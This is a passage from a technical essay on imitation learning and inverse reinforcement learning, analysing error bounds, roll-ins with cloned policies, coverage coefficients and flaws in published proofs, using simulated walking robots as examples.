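Replay estimation combines the strengths of both methods. The program divides the demonstrations into two halves and trains a clone on the first. It then runs the clone many times from the normal start and keeps each run only until the clone reaches a state where its actions are no longer reliable. These runs show where the expert's known actions lead, with much less random variation than a few demonstrations. The second half of the demonstrations supplies the rest of the expert's averages. In the two-state task, the replays would bring the estimate close to an even split, so the learner would have little reason to choose the worse action.

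This method does not need resets to arbitrary states, but it does need a clone that is reliable in at least some states. With very few demonstrations, most of the clone's runs would leave those states early, and the estimate would depend mainly on the original demonstrations. Running the clone also helps less when the environment has little randomness, because the runs are then similar.

An earlier version, Mimic-MD, assumes that the learner knows exactly how the environment works. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that its loss is at most on the order of min(|S|H^(3/2)/N, H√(|S|/N)). The best lower bound at the time was |S|H/N, and *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) lists the gap between the upper and lower bounds as an open problem. The 2022 replay paper describes the H^(3/2) rate as optimal and reaches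 it with a simulator instead of exact knowledge of the environment.

The next table compares the bounds for 100 states and a horizon of 50. It leaves out constant factors and caps the loss at 50, the most a learner can lose.

| Complete demonstrations | Cloning | IRL | IRL with replay estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 25,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 250,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |

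IRL has a clear advantage at 2,500 demonstrations, and cloning matches plain IRL at 250,000. But at 100 demonstrations, none of the three bounds rules out complete failure, so they cannot explain how a robot might learn to walk from a single recording.

### Cloning without the horizon penalty

Foster and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to cloning. They study cloning with *log loss*, which penalises a policy by the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. With N complete demonstrations, the learner's loss is at most

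8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / N,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and R is the largest total reward an episode can give. If each step can give up to one point, R equals H and the loss grows linearly with the horizon. If the whole episode is worth at most one point, the bound has no explicit dependence on the horizon.

The reason is easiest to see when every candidate policy is deterministic. We can count the episodes that contain at least one wrong action, rather than the wrong actions themselves. The learner and the expert behave identically until their first disagreement, so an episode is equally likely to contain a disagreement whichever of them is in control. An error rate measured on the expert's episodes therefore also holds for the learner's. The older analysis gained an extra factor of H in moving from one to the other. An episode with a disagreement can lose at most R in reward.

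A policy that disagrees with the expert in more than a fraction p of episodes has a chance of at most (1 − p)^N, which is less than e^(−pN), of matching all N demonstrations. The chance that any such policy among the |Π| candidates matches them all is therefore at most |Π|e^(−pN). Setting this bound to δ gives p = ln(|Π|/δ)/N. If ln(|Π|/δ) is 10 and there are 100 demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits them all will disagree with the expert in at most ten percent of new episodes, regardless of episode length.

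The result requires that the candidate policies include the expert's, that the expert be deterministic, and that the policy use the same parameters at every step, as a single neural network does. With a separate policy for each step, the logarithm of the number of policies is proportional to H, which brings back the factor of H² and makes the result consistent with the earlier lower bound. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations may again have to grow as H², even with only two candidate policies.

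Under the three conditions, even questioning the expert does not improve results in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states and two policies in which every method loses on the order of H/N, although no single mistake loses more than one point. Most imitation systems use one network for all steps, so the result undermines the common view that cloning is inherently worse over long horizons.

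They tested the prediction by cloning a trained Walker2d controller at several horizons, scaling the rewards so that the expert always earned the same total. The clone's shortfall did not increase significantly with the horizon. It did increase in a language task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complicated policy. In all the tests the clone had the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. Under misspecification, where every candidate policy makes some errors on the expert's states, the horizon penalty can return, and ordinary cloning can lose up to RH times the lowest error rate among those policies.

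For small datasets, N is the more important limitation. If the logarithm is 10, the formula rules out a total loss only with more than 80 demonstrations, and the simplified argument only with more than ten. A clone trained on part of one episode has far less data than either requires. Foster and colleagues weaken the claim that cloning fails on long tasks, but they do not show that cloning works from very little data.

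### Learning from one demonstration or less

IRL has succeeded with such small amounts, at least in simulation. In 2025, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues reported experiments to find the least expert data from which MM, the ordinary form of IRL, could still learn to control each of three simulated robots. All three amounts were less than one complete episode. These minimums leave no margin, and finding them presumably required checking the learner against the true reward, which an engineer with a new task would not have.

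The best-known earlier result comes from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a form of IRL introduced by Ho and Ermon in 2016 in which a neural network learns the reward. Xu and colleagues report that GAIL nearly matched the expert on 1,000-step walking tasks after a single demonstration, while cloning did not. Two older IRL methods that match averages, FEM and GTAL, also did well from one demonstration, so the neural reward cannot be the whole explanation. Later studies found similar results in the Atari games Pong and Breakout.

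Xu and colleagues offer an explanation based on what happens after a mistake. They consider tasks in which a wrong action sends the learner to a bad state that it cannot leave and that gives no reward, much as a fall ends a walk. They analyse a version of IRL that minimises the total difference between the learner's and the expert's visitation frequencies, and prove that its expected loss is at most of the order of

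min(1, √(|S|/N)).

The bound on the loss does not depend on the horizon. Even with one demonstration, the loss is at most about one step of reward, whether the episode lasts 50 steps or 1,000.

An IRL learner can use the later steps of an episode to choose actions in states that the demonstration does not contain. Suppose the robot is in a posture that was never demonstrated. A clone has no expert action to copy there, but the IRL learner can try both a longer stride and a locked knee. The locked knee makes the robot fall and stay on the floor for the rest of the episode. Since the expert is never on the floor, every later step differs greatly from the demonstration, so the longer stride is the better match. Some loss can remain because the last step has no later steps to guide it.

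The cliff that makes cloning errors harmful therefore helps an IRL learner, which can make the fatal mistake during training and learn from its consequences. Xu and colleagues also show that if actions do not change the state, later steps give no information about earlier ones, and the loss can again be of the order of H√(|S|/N), up to a maximum of H.

The proof covers tasks with a finite number of states and assumes that the algorithm solves the imitation game well. A simulated robot has continuous states, and its learner may never find the stride that avoids the fall. So the result explains why a few demonstrations can contain enough information, but we can infer little from it about how much practice the robot needs to use that information.

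### Why walking may flatter IRL

Walking is an unusually favourable test for small datasets. A steady gait repeats, so a short recording may cover most of what the expert does. If a stride takes 25 time steps, 50 consecutive pairs contain two complete strides, and an episode of 1,000 time steps contains 40 versions of the same stride. In a maze, by contrast, the first 50 time steps may cover only the first corridor and none of the remaining route to the goal. Foster and colleagues chose the walking task Walker2d partly because a longer horizon does not make the task more difficult.

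Repetition helps cloning too, but a few clean strides suit IRL better, because it can discover through practice the recoveries that they leave out.

A more serious concern is that walking simulations often stop when the robot falls. If the learned reward is positive at every step, a robot that stays up longer collects more of it. For example, if the reward is 0.5 for every state and action, a robot that falls at step 100 collects 50, and one that stays upright for 1,000 steps collects 500. Reinforcement learning will then teach the robot not to fall, even though this reward contains no information from the expert.

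Adding a constant to the reward raises the expert's and the learner's averages per step by the same amount, so comparing those averages cannot reveal the constant. The inner loop, however, adds up rewards over an episode, so the constant counts once for every step the robot survives. A constant of −0.5 could therefore make falling immediately the robot's best option. The design of the reward network may decide whether the robot tries to survive. For example, a network whose output always lies between 0 and 1 favours survival from the start.

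The bias disappears if every episode has the same length, as the theory usually assumes. A program can ensure this by treating a fall as a state that lasts until step H and learning a reward for that state too. Xu and colleagues use this arrangement in their model, so their explanation does not depend on the survival bias. In experiments that end the episode at a fall, both the survival bias and the effect they describe may contribute to a good score.

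Standard scores make it harder to separate what a learner gained from the demonstrations from the effect of an always-positive reward, which favors longer episodes. Walker2d's true reward includes points for staying alive as well as for moving forward, so a robot that has learned only to stand still earns part of the expert's score. In a maze where the episode ends at the goal, an always-positive reward hurts performance because the learner earns more by never arriving.

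A simple control for measuring the bias would be to train the same robot with a constant positive reward and no demonstrations. Any score it reached would come from survival alone, so only improvement beyond that score would be evidence of imitation. Forward speed would be a particularly useful measure because a constant reward does not encourage the robot to move forward.

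## Replacing resets with a cloned policy

A learner with start-state access has to reach practice states through actions, but another policy can take those actions for it. In a *roll-in*, a policy cloned from the demonstrations runs from the normal start for part of the episode, then hands control to the learner. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues used roll-ins in place of expert resets on three simulated robots, Ant, Humanoid and Hopper. They treated the robots as if software could not set their state directly.

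Roll-ins change only the inner loop of IRL:

1. Collect the state-action pairs whose states would have served as resets, and train a cloned policy on them.
2. Begin each practice episode at the environment's normal start.
3. With probability α, draw a time t at random between 0 and H, and run the cloned policy for t steps.
4. Hand control to the learner, which acts for the remaining H − t steps.
5. With probability 1 − α, skip the roll-in and let the learner act from the first step.

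The episodes without a roll-in matter because the finished controller has to work without the clone. If α were 1 and H were 1,000, t would be 0 in about one episode in a thousand, so the robot would rarely practise setting off from standing.

The three algorithms in the experiment differ only in whether they use a clone and what data it trains on. MM, or ordinary IRL, uses no clone. FILTER trains its clone on the expert's pairs. GUITAR (Guiding Imitaters with Arbitrary Resets), which Espinosa-Dice and colleagues introduced, trains its clone on a mixture of the expert's pairs and offline data, which are recordings of another, often worse, policy. In one sentence of their paper, they describe GUITAR's clone as trained only on the expert's pairs, but this looks like a mistake, since they specify the mixture in the implementation details. GUITAR does not use the offline data in the reward update,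 where they could teach the reward to favour a worse policy's habits.

The published paper does not give the value of α for these robots. An earlier draft, *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning Without Compounding Errors* by Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, lists 0.5 for both FILTER and GUITAR. Swamy and colleagues had favoured the same equal mix for walking robots.

The baseline clones in the same experiment train for 300,000 updates on as few as 50 expert pairs. Even with one pair per update, each pair would be used about 6,000 times. With that much training, a network can fit the 50 pairs almost perfectly and still learn nothing about a posture a few degrees away from them.

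### Where a roll-in leaves the learner

A roll-in runs the cloned policy for t steps and starts the learner from the state the clone reaches, instead of resetting the learner to a recorded state. If the clone copied the expert perfectly, these starting states would follow the expert's state distribution at time t. With an imperfect clone, their distribution usually moves further from the expert's as t grows.

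In practice, some resets are already close to roll-ins. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues built on *garage*, the code released with *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024). To reset a robot to step t of a demonstration, this code restarts the simulator with a fixed random seed and replays the expert's first t − 1 actions. Restoring the recorded positions and speeds instead had not worked well enough, because when the programmers replayed the expert's actions from a restored state, the robot drifted further and further from the recording. They suspect that the simulator, MuJoCo, carries over accelerations from the previous step, which positions and speeds do not include. Switching this feature off might have fixed the drift, but the experts they trained with it off, and otherwise the usual settings, performed worse.

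Replay works only if the robot starts in exactly the same pose and every footfall has the same effect, which is possible in a seeded simulator but not on a physical robot. A cloned policy chooses each action from the robot's current state, so it can correct small deviations as long as the robot stays near the states the policy was trained on.

A clone can also continue walking after the recording ends, though it may fail. If a recording contains only the first 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode, replay cannot reach the 95 percent of times drawn between 0 and 1,000 that fall after step 50.

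The two methods also need different recordings. Restoring a state directly requires a recording of the full state but not the expert's actions. Ren and colleagues note that FILTER can use demonstrations without action labels, such as a record of a robot's motion without its torques. Training a clone requires the actions, but the recorded states only need to include what the policy will observe.

An advantage of roll-ins over resets is that they cannot put the robot in a state it is unable to reach. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but cannot get there. With expert resets, the humanoid could spend much of its training on a landing it will never need. A clone uses the same motors as the learner and starts from the same place, so every state it reaches is one that some controller of that robot can reach. In these experiments,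 all the policies are networks with two layers of 256 units, so the learner could in principle take the same route as the clone.

The same advantage applies when the expert has a different body. In a separate test, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues changed the limb sizes and joint ranges of simulated robots. They had to leave out FILTER because placing the learner in the expert's states would have meant deforming its body. A cloned policy could still run on the altered robot, since the number of joints is the same, but it would apply torques suited to the expert's body, and the robot might fall almost at once.

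For GUITAR, a roll-in differs from a reset even if the clone fits its data well. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues made the offline data by running the expert's policy and sometimes substituting a random action, with a probability of 0.25 on Ant. Resets to these data would include the awkward postures that follow random actions, but a clone that minimises squared error learns the average action in each state. If the random torques average zero and the offline data greatly outnumber the expert data, the clone will apply about three quarters of the expert's torque at every step. The learner would then start from postures produced by consistently weak torques, which may be quite different from those produced by the expert's full torques with occasional random actions.

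### What a roll-in costs

Restoring a recorded state takes no steps in the environment, but a roll-in to time t takes t steps. Suppose H = 1,000 and α = 0.5. A random time between 0 and 1,000 averages 500, so a completed roll-in takes 500 steps on average. Half of the episodes have a roll-in, so roll-ins average 250 steps per episode, or a quarter of all steps if every episode runs to full length. For other values of α, the share is α/2.

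This share changes considerably when robots fall. The table is based on the assumptions that a fall ends the episode, the clone falls a fixed number of steps after the normal start, and the learner falls a fixed number of steps after taking control.

| Clone falls after | Learner falls after | Clone's share of all steps | Roll-ins that reach the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | never | 25% | 100% |
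| never | 100 steps | 72% | 100% |
| 100 steps | 100 steps | 46% | 10% |
| 100 steps | never | 8% | 10% |

The second row resembles early training with a good clone. A pair of episodes, one with a roll-in and one without, contains 500 steps by the clone and 195 by the learner. Most of the robot's time is therefore spent reaching states where the learner soon falls, although those short attempts may be exactly the practice it needs.

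When the clone is poor, as in the third and fourth rows, nine in ten roll-ins end before the learner has acted. The published procedure has no rule for this case. An engineer could measure how long the clone usually stays upright and draw t from that range, but the learner would then have to reach all later states by itself.

Shorter roll-ins may be enough for walking, since a steady gait repeats, but they would not help in a maze. For walking, drawing t between 0 and 100 would reduce the clone's share of full-length episodes from 25 percent to 2.5 percent and give the clone fewer chances to fall.

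The extra steps do not by themselves bring back the exponential search that expert resets avoid. In the 50-step tree, the 100 attempts of the backward search take 2,550 steps with resets, because each attempt runs only from its fork to a leaf. If the learner instead follows a perfect clone to each fork, every attempt takes the full 50 steps and the total is 5,000, about twice as many.

With roll-ins, practising later parts of an episode takes many more steps than practising earlier parts. To practise the last 10 steps of a 1,000-step task, a learner needs 10 steps per attempt with resets and 1,000 with roll-ins. An algorithm such as PSDP, which trains the last step first, would therefore begin with the practice that takes the most steps.

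### Counting and storing the clone's steps

The implementation details in both versions of the work by Espinosa-Dice and colleagues do not specify whether the reported number of environment steps includes the clone's steps. This affects any comparison with MM, which has no roll-ins. If the count includes only the learner's steps, a run of a million steps at α = 0.5 involves about 1.33 million in the environment, even when no robot falls. The uncounted share is larger early in training. In the second row of the table, the learner's first 100,000 steps would come with about 256,000 steps by the clone. If the count includes the clone's steps too, MM and FILTER use the same amount of interaction, but FILTER's learner takes fewer of the steps itself.

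The program could add the clone's steps to the *replay buffer*, the store of past transitions (each a state, an action and the next state) on which the inner loop trains. The inner loop uses Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that can learn from transitions produced by any policy. Changes in the reward would not prevent this, because the program scores stored transitions with the current reward each time it trains on them.

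If the program stores the clone's transitions, each roll-in gives the learner examples of another policy's behaviour and a new starting state. The buffer holds a million transitions, the planned length of training, so those from early roll-ins would stay in it until the end. A good clone's transitions might then speed up learning even if the new starting states did not, much as expert data in the buffer can. If the program discards the clone's transitions, each roll-in gives the learner only a starting state.

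A simple control would separate the two effects by starting every MM episode normally but adding the same number of the clone's transitions to MM's buffer. If MM then learned as fast as FILTER, the starting states would not be the reason for FILTER's advantage. MM's step count should also include the steps needed to produce those transitions.

The clone's steps should in any case stay out of the learner's data for the reward update, which uses four trajectories sampled at the end of each outer iteration. If some of these trajectories began with a roll-in by the clone, the reward might start to penalise mistakes that only the clone makes. The learner cannot remove those mistakes by changing its own behaviour, so the reward would focus less on the ones it can correct.

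### Other uses of a guiding policy

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) divides the episode similarly, but in the opposite order. In its algorithm, AggreVaTe, the learner's policy, sometimes mixed with the expert's, runs until a random time. The program then tries an action, and the expert finishes the episode. The outcome shows how good that action is if an expert takes over afterwards. AggreVaTe therefore trains the learner in the states it reaches, but it needs an expert who can take over from any of them, which a clone cannot do reliably.

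No-Regret Policy Iteration (NRPI), from the same 2014 paper, is closer to FILTER. The learner starts in states drawn from a chosen distribution, tries an action and finishes the episode itself. Ren and colleagues class NRPI, like PSDP, as needing arbitrary resets. However, roll-ins can supply the starting states without arbitrary resets, provided the guiding policy visits the states a good policy would visit.

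Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning (JSRL), which Uchendu and colleagues published in 2022, is the method most similar to the roll-in procedure. An existing *guide policy* controls the first part of each episode, then a new policy takes over. The main difference is that JSRL trains on a known reward, so it can measure progress directly. At first the guide controls almost the entire episode. Once the two policies together perform well enough, JSRL moves the hand-over earlier, until the new policy can control the whole episode. This is similar to PSDP's backward order, except that JSRL trains one policy throughout and moves the hand-over only when performance is good enough. A simpler variant draws the hand-over time at random in each episode, as Espinosa-Dice and colleagues do.

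JSRL's theory assumes that the guide visits the states an optimal policy would visit, at least in the features that matter for choosing actions. The guide's own actions can be poor. A robot that walks too slowly may still pass through useful postures, and the new policy can learn to speed up from there. Under this assumption, a clone can be a useful guide without matching the expert's score, but it must stay upright long enough to reach the right states.

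Moving the hand-over time gradually is harder in IRL because the reward changes with every outer iteration, so a higher score may reflect a new reward instead of a better policy. A program could compare the learner with the clone under the current reward, but a learner that matches a bad clone may still be far from the expert. Choosing hand-over times at random avoids this problem, but many roll-ins then end in states the learner cannot yet handle.

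Go-Explore, the Atari algorithm that reloaded saved states, also has a version that works without reloading, described in *First Return, Then Explore* (Ecoffet et al., 2021). This version picks a promising state from its archive, and a policy trained to reach specified targets returns to it before exploring further. This assumes that the policy can learn to reach such targets reliably, but it does not require an expert. The policy also keeps improving during training, unlike a clone trained on a fixed set of demonstrations.

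Having a target also lets the program check whether the return succeeded. In the roll-in procedure of Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, the learner takes over after t steps even if the robot is about to fall. A roll-in could instead use the test from replay estimation to hand over control as soon as the clone's actions become unreliable, before the clone makes things worse. The learner would then practise from states where the demonstrations stop being useful. With only 50 pairs to learn from, though, the test itself might be unreliable.

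All of these roll-in methods still require returning the robot to its normal start after each episode, which can be the most laborious part of training on a physical robot. *Leave no Trace* (2017) trains a reset policy to do this alongside the task policy. A value function estimates how well the reset policy can recover from the current state, and the program interrupts the task policy when it is about to enter a state from which the robot cannot return. In experiments this greatly reduced the number of manual resets. The reset policy does not have to be good at first, but its value estimates must become accurate enough to trigger the interruption in time. The same kind of estimate could be used to stop a clone before it topples the robot during a roll-in.

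*REBOOT* applies learned resets to physical hardware, a four-fingered hand with 16 joints on a six-jointed robot arm. At the start of each training episode, the program picks one of two reset policies at random, one with 80 percent probability and the other with 20. The two policies trained on different data, so if one gets stuck in a state, the other is unlikely to, and training can continue. Roll-ins could likewise choose at random between clones trained on different data, such as FILTER's expert-only clone and GUITAR's mixed one. A single expert-only clone trained on 50 pairs may fail in the same posture every time, in which case the learner would never practise what comes after it.

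## How well the starting states cover the expert's

The *coverage coefficient* measures how far a set of starting states neglects the states a good policy visits. For each state, it divides the share of time a target policy spends there by the share of practice episodes that start there, and it takes the largest of these ratios:

C = max over states s of d(s) / ρ(s).

Here d is the state-visitation distribution of the target, usually the expert, and ρ is the reset distribution. If the expert spends 2 percent of its time with the left foot about to land, and 0.5 percent of practice episodes start in that posture, then d/ρ for that state is 4. C is 1 if the two distributions match and infinite if the expert visits a state where no episode starts.

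The coefficient C converts a bound for the states where the learner practises into a bound for the states the expert visits. Suppose that in a starting state the learner could gain at most 0.2 points on average by changing its next action. Each state the expert visits is at most C times rarer among the starting states than in the expert's episodes, so in those states the learner could gain at most 0.2 × C points on average. This bound is 0.4 points when C is 2 and 200 points when C is 1,000.

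Joint angles vary continuously, so a finite list of recorded states contains almost none of the possible postures, and a coefficient computed from the list itself would be infinite. The theorems instead use a coefficient that compares the policies that produced the recordings, and they add a separate term to account for the limited number of recorded pairs.

### A clone that drifts off the path

Suppose the expert follows a path of 1,000 different states, and a clone leaves the path with probability 0.01 at each step and never returns. The clone's chance of still being on the path after t steps is 0.99^t, which is 37 percent at step 100, 0.7 percent at step 500 and 0.004 percent at step 1,000. The expert visits every state equally often, but roll-ins of random length end in the last state far less often than the expert visits it, so the coefficient is 1/0.99^1000, or about 23,000. It doubles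 if half of the practice episodes skip the roll-in.

About 10 percent of the roll-ins end on the path, and 95 percent of those end within the first 300 steps. Only about one in 133,000 roll-ins ends on the path during the last 100 steps. A training run of a million steps allows about a thousand full-length episodes, so the learner would almost certainly never start from the end of the task.

Cutting the clone's error rate by a factor of ten, to 0.001, cuts the coefficient by a factor of more than 8,000, to about 2.7. At this error rate, 37 percent of clones are still on the path at step 1,000, and 63 percent of roll-ins end on the path.

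The assumption that the clone never returns matters just as much. If the clone leaves the path with probability p at each step and returns with probability q, the share of time it spends on the path approaches q/(p + q).

| Chance of leaving per step | Chance of returning per step | On the path at step 1,000 | Coverage coefficient | Roll-ins that end on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.004% | 23,000 | 10% |
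| 0.01 | 0.001 | 9% | 11 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 91% | 1.1 | 91% |
| 0.001 | 0 | 37% | 2.7 | 63% |

Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of recovery at each step lowers the coefficient from 23,000 to 11, although most roll-ins still end off the path. A four-legged robot may often recover from a stumble, but a humanoid that has fallen over usually won't, and it can't if the fall ends the episode.

The table also assumes that every step of the task has its own state. If a walking robot repeats the same 25 postures in every stride, an early roll-in supplies the same states as a late one. With an error rate of 0.01 and no recovery, the coefficient is then about 11 instead of 23,000.

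A large coefficient suggests that learning may fail, but does not prove it. The coefficient accounts only for the states where practice starts, but a learner that starts at step 200 and walks well will reach step 300 by itself. Ordinary IRL starts every episode at the normal start, so its coefficient on the 1,000-state path is infinite, but it can still learn when the reward guides it forward.

### Gains the policy class cannot reach

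Good coverage does not help a learner that cannot use what it finds. PSDP's guarantee assumes policy completeness, which a policy class either has or lacks. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues replace this all-or-nothing condition with a *policy completeness error*, which measures how far the class falls short. For a current policy π and a reward r, the error is

average over expert states of [max over actions a of A(s, a)] − max over policies π′ in Π of [average over expert states of A(s, π′(s))],

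where A is the advantage of an action over continuing with π. The first term is the gain from picking the best action separately in each state. The other is the largest gain that any single policy in the class can achieve.

Suppose a robot's sensors cannot distinguish two equally common postures, and its current policy always takes a short stride. A long stride would gain 4 points in one posture and lose 2 in the other. A robot that could distinguish them would lengthen its stride only where it helps, for an average gain of 2. This robot has to treat both postures alike, so the best it can do is take the long stride every time, for an average gain of 1, which makes the completeness error 2 − 1 = 1.

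Early in training, the learned reward may differ greatly from the true one, so Espinosa-Dice and colleagues take the largest error over the policy and reward classes. They call it ε_Π, and it lies between 0 and H.

With unlimited expert data and resets to the expert's states, they prove that the learner's expected loss is at most

H²ε + Hε_Π + H√(ln|R| / n),

where ε is the accuracy of PSDP, |R| is the number of rewards and n is the number of reward updates. The learner here is the average of the policies from all n outer iterations.

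The bound follows from the performance difference lemma, under which the expert's lead over PSDP's policy equals the sum of the advantages of the expert's actions along its own path. Each advantage is at most that of the best action in the same state. In the expert's states, PSDP's policy is within Hε per step of the gain achievable within the policy class, and the gain that the class cannot achieve averages at most ε_Π. Summing Hε + ε_Π over H steps gives the first two terms. The resets have to cover the expert's states because the lemma averages over them.

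More practice shrinks the term H²ε but not the term Hε_Π, which depends only on the task, the policies and the rewards. If ε_Π is as large as H, the loss can again grow with the square of the horizon, but if ε_Π stays constant as the horizon grows, the loss grows only linearly. The expert's policy need not be in the policy class. The last term measures how far the outer loop lags behind the worst reward. In the simulated robot experiments, a training run of a million steps with an update every 10,000 has 100 updates. With that many updates and about 1,100 rewards, the last term comes to 0.26H.

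A bound that grows linearly with H can be too loose to be useful. Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than H. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues suggest ε = 1/H to make the first term linear, but H²ε then equals H, a bound that every policy already meets. The robot that cannot tell two postures apart has an error of 1, which also gives a term of H. For a useful guarantee, ε has to be a small fraction of 1/H, and ε_Π has to be well below 1.

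Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis overlooks the ability to recover from mistakes. The completeness error does not directly measure the difference between a cliff, where no policy can recover, and level ground, where most can.

### Adding offline data to the starting states

A handful of expert pairs gives the learner few places to start. GUITAR adds offline data, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues extend their bound to N expert pairs and M offline pairs. To keep it short, they assume that PSDP finds the exact optimum, so the term with ε disappears. With probability at least 1 − δ, they state, the loss is at most

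H × min{ε_mix(1 + √(K/N)), C_B × ε_mix(1 + √(K/(N + M)))} + H√(ln(|R|/δ) / N) + H√(ln|R| / n).

Here ε_mix is the completeness error over the pooled expert and offline states, and K is ln(|Π||R|/δ). C_B is the offline policy's coverage coefficient with respect to the expert. The formula omits constant factors, as does the theorem.

The minimum is over two estimates of what the learner can still gain in the expert's states. One uses only the N expert pairs. The other uses all N + M pairs, which reduces the sampling error but introduces a factor of C_B because the offline policy visits some of the expert's states too rarely. If the offline data came from the expert, C_B would be 1 and the learner would in effect have N + M expert pairs for its resets.

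Offline data do nothing for the term H√(ln(|R|/δ)/N), the sampling error of the reward comparison, which stays at about 0.45H for 50 expert pairs.

In an earlier version of the work, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues say that offline data help when the estimate with offline data is the smaller one. Since ε_mix appears on both sides, it cancels, which leaves

C_B(1 + √(K/(N + M))) < 1 + √(K/N).

For K = 20, N = 50 and M = 450, offline data lower the bound only if C_B is below 1.36, so the offline policy must visit each of the expert's states at least 73 percent as often as the expert does. Unlimited offline data would raise this limit only to 1.63. With 600 expert pairs, the limit for unlimited offline data is 1.18, because a larger expert dataset leaves less sampling error to remove. The workshop draft by Espinosa Dice and colleagues reverses the inequality, presumably by mistake, since the reversed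 condition holds exactly when offline data raise the bound.

Few offline policies would meet these limits on a path without recovery. A policy that takes a random action a quarter of the time, like the one that produced the Ant data, would have a coefficient of 1.33 after one step and 1.78 after two. In a real gait, the coefficient depends almost entirely on how well the robot recovers from random actions.

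The inequality is also not enough to decide whether to add offline data, because both sides are for a learner that practises on the pooled states. The decision requires comparing this learner with one that practises only on the expert's states, whose completeness error, ε_E, may be different. Offline states might seem to help, because they come from a policy that the robot can follow, so ε_mix may be small.

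The factor C_B cancels that advantage. The policy that comes closest to the best actions on the pooled states misses an average gain of ε_mix there. The expert's states are at most C_B times rarer in the pool than in the expert's episodes, so the same policy misses at most C_B × ε_mix on the expert's states. Apart from sampling error, ε_E therefore cannot exceed C_B × ε_mix. When the target is the expert, offline data can thus improve the bound only by reducing sampling error, not by adding states that suit the learner better.

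### A missing weight in the proof

The estimate that uses only the expert pairs is meant to guarantee that useless offline data do no harm. Its proof contains an error. The average gain over the pooled states is a weighted average,

N/(N + M) × (average over expert pairs) + M/(N + M) × (average over offline pairs),

but Espinosa-Dice and colleagues write it as the sum of the two averages, without the weights. They conclude that if the pooled average is at most ε_mix, the expert average is too.

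A small example shows that this does not follow. Suppose there are 50 expert pairs and 450 offline pairs, and the learner could still gain one point in each expert state and nothing in the offline states. The average gain still available is 0.1 over the pooled pairs but 1 over the expert pairs. With the weights restored, the expert average can be as large as ε_mix × (N + M)/N, which is ten times the printed limit for these numbers.

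The corrected estimate grows without limit as M increases, so the guarantee against useless data disappears. This matches what happens in training, where a program that adds 50,000 offline states to 50 expert states and samples them all equally will reset to an expert state only about once in a thousand resets. The program can avoid this by drawing a fixed share of its resets from the expert data. If that share is a half, each expert state is drawn at least half as often as it would be from the expert data alone, and the coefficient stays at or below 2 however many offline pairs there are.

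The missing weights do not affect the estimate that relies on offline data. In fact, the coefficient of the equally sampled pool is at most

(N + M) / (N + M/C_B),

which is never larger than either C_B or (N + M)/N. For 50 expert pairs, 450 offline pairs and C_B = 4, it is about 3.1.

The proof's calculation of the sampling error causes more trouble, because it assumes that no single gain exceeds ε_mix when only the average is known not to. An average of 0.1 over 50 states could come from a gain of 5 in one state and none in the others. The only safe limit on a single gain is H, which makes the sampling part of the completeness term of order H²√(K/N). For H = 1,000 and K = 20, this falls below H only when N exceeds 20 million.

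A sharper inequality that uses the small average would need N to be on the order of HK, or 20,000 pairs, which is still far more than the 50 available for Ant. The bound for unlimited expert data uses neither of these steps and still holds, but the proof does not establish linear growth for small datasets.

### Competing with the best policy the robot can follow

If the robot cannot do what the expert does, the expert's states may be the wrong ones to cover. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore propose covering the states visited by π*, the best policy in the learner's class under the true reward. They extend their analysis with a new coefficient, the largest ratio of how often π* visits a state to how often the offline policy does.

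This argument switches from averaging the gain over the expert's states to averaging it over those of π*, and then over the offline policy's. The first switch adds a term that depends on the total variation distance between the expert's states and those of π*, which is 0 if the two distributions match and 1 if they share no states. Offline data cannot reduce this term. Since a single gain can be as large as H, the term can increase the loss by up to H² times this distance. With H = 1,000, a distance of 0.001 could make the bound useless.

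When the expert and π* take different routes, the distance is close to 1, so the bound gives no guarantee for GUITAR or any other algorithm. Covering π* has the most intuitive appeal in this case, but the evidence for it under strong misspecification comes from experiments.

### From recorded states to roll-ins

These theorems all apply to a learner that resets to recorded states. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues apply the coverage argument to roll-ins informally, without proving a bound. They use the clone's score to estimate how well its roll-ins cover the expert's states.

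Part of the argument does carry over. PSDP can train from any reset distribution, including the states a clone reaches. If C is the clone's coverage coefficient, the average gain left in the expert's states is at most C times the average gain left in the clone's, so the first two terms of the unlimited-data bound become

C × (H²ε + Hε_Π),

with ε_Π now measured over the clone's states. At C = 2.7 this may still be useful. At C = 23,000 it is not.

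More roll-ins do not reduce C. They give a better sample of the states the clone visits but cannot add states it never reaches. In the theorem for offline data, M is the number of independent draws from the states a fixed policy visits. A clone can produce any number of starting states, but the limited data it was trained on still determine where those states lie.

The clone's score is a better measure of average coverage than of the coefficient. On the 1,000-state path, suppose the robot earns one point for each step on the path and nothing elsewhere. A clone with an error rate of 0.01 then earns about 10 percent of the expert's total, and about 10 percent of its roll-ins end on the path. The two percentages match because each is the chance of still being on the path, averaged over the episode.

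Clones with the same score can have very different coefficients. A clone that follows the path perfectly but always stops at step 900 earns 90 percent of the expert's total, yet its coefficient is infinite because it never supplies the last 100 states. A clone could also score badly and still supply good starting states, like a guide policy in JSRL. An engineer could check coverage by comparing the states directly, for instance by training a classifier to tell roll-in states from recorded ones, although a classifier trained with only 50 recorded pairs would be weak.

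### Mazes where the expert's route is closed

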